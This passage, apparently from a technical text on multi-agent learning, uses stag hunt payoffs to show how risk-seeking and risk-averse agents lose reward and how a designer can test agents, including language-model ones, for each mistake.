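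A designer who cares about the average return should therefore estimate how often future partners will cooperate. In the stag hunt, an agent with β = 1 hunts stag with a partner who helps only 30 percent of the time, and averages 1.2 instead of the 2.7 it could get by hunting hare. An agent with β = −1 hunts hare with a partner who helps 85 percent of the time, and averages 2.15 instead of the 3.4 it could get by hunting stag. A designer who cares more about the worst case may accept the loss from hunting hare with a reliable partner to avoid the loss from hunting stag with an unreliable one. If the agents are built on language models, the designer should also measure the risk attitudes they already have.

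These two mistakes show up in different tests. Agents that are too cautious learn smoothly and get steady rewards, so their training records don't reveal the problem. The designer can detect it by making both agents take the riskier action and checking whether they earn more. Agents that are too optimistic do well with the partners they trained with, and their losses appear only when the designer pairs them with unfamiliar partners or deliberately makes a familiar one fail.
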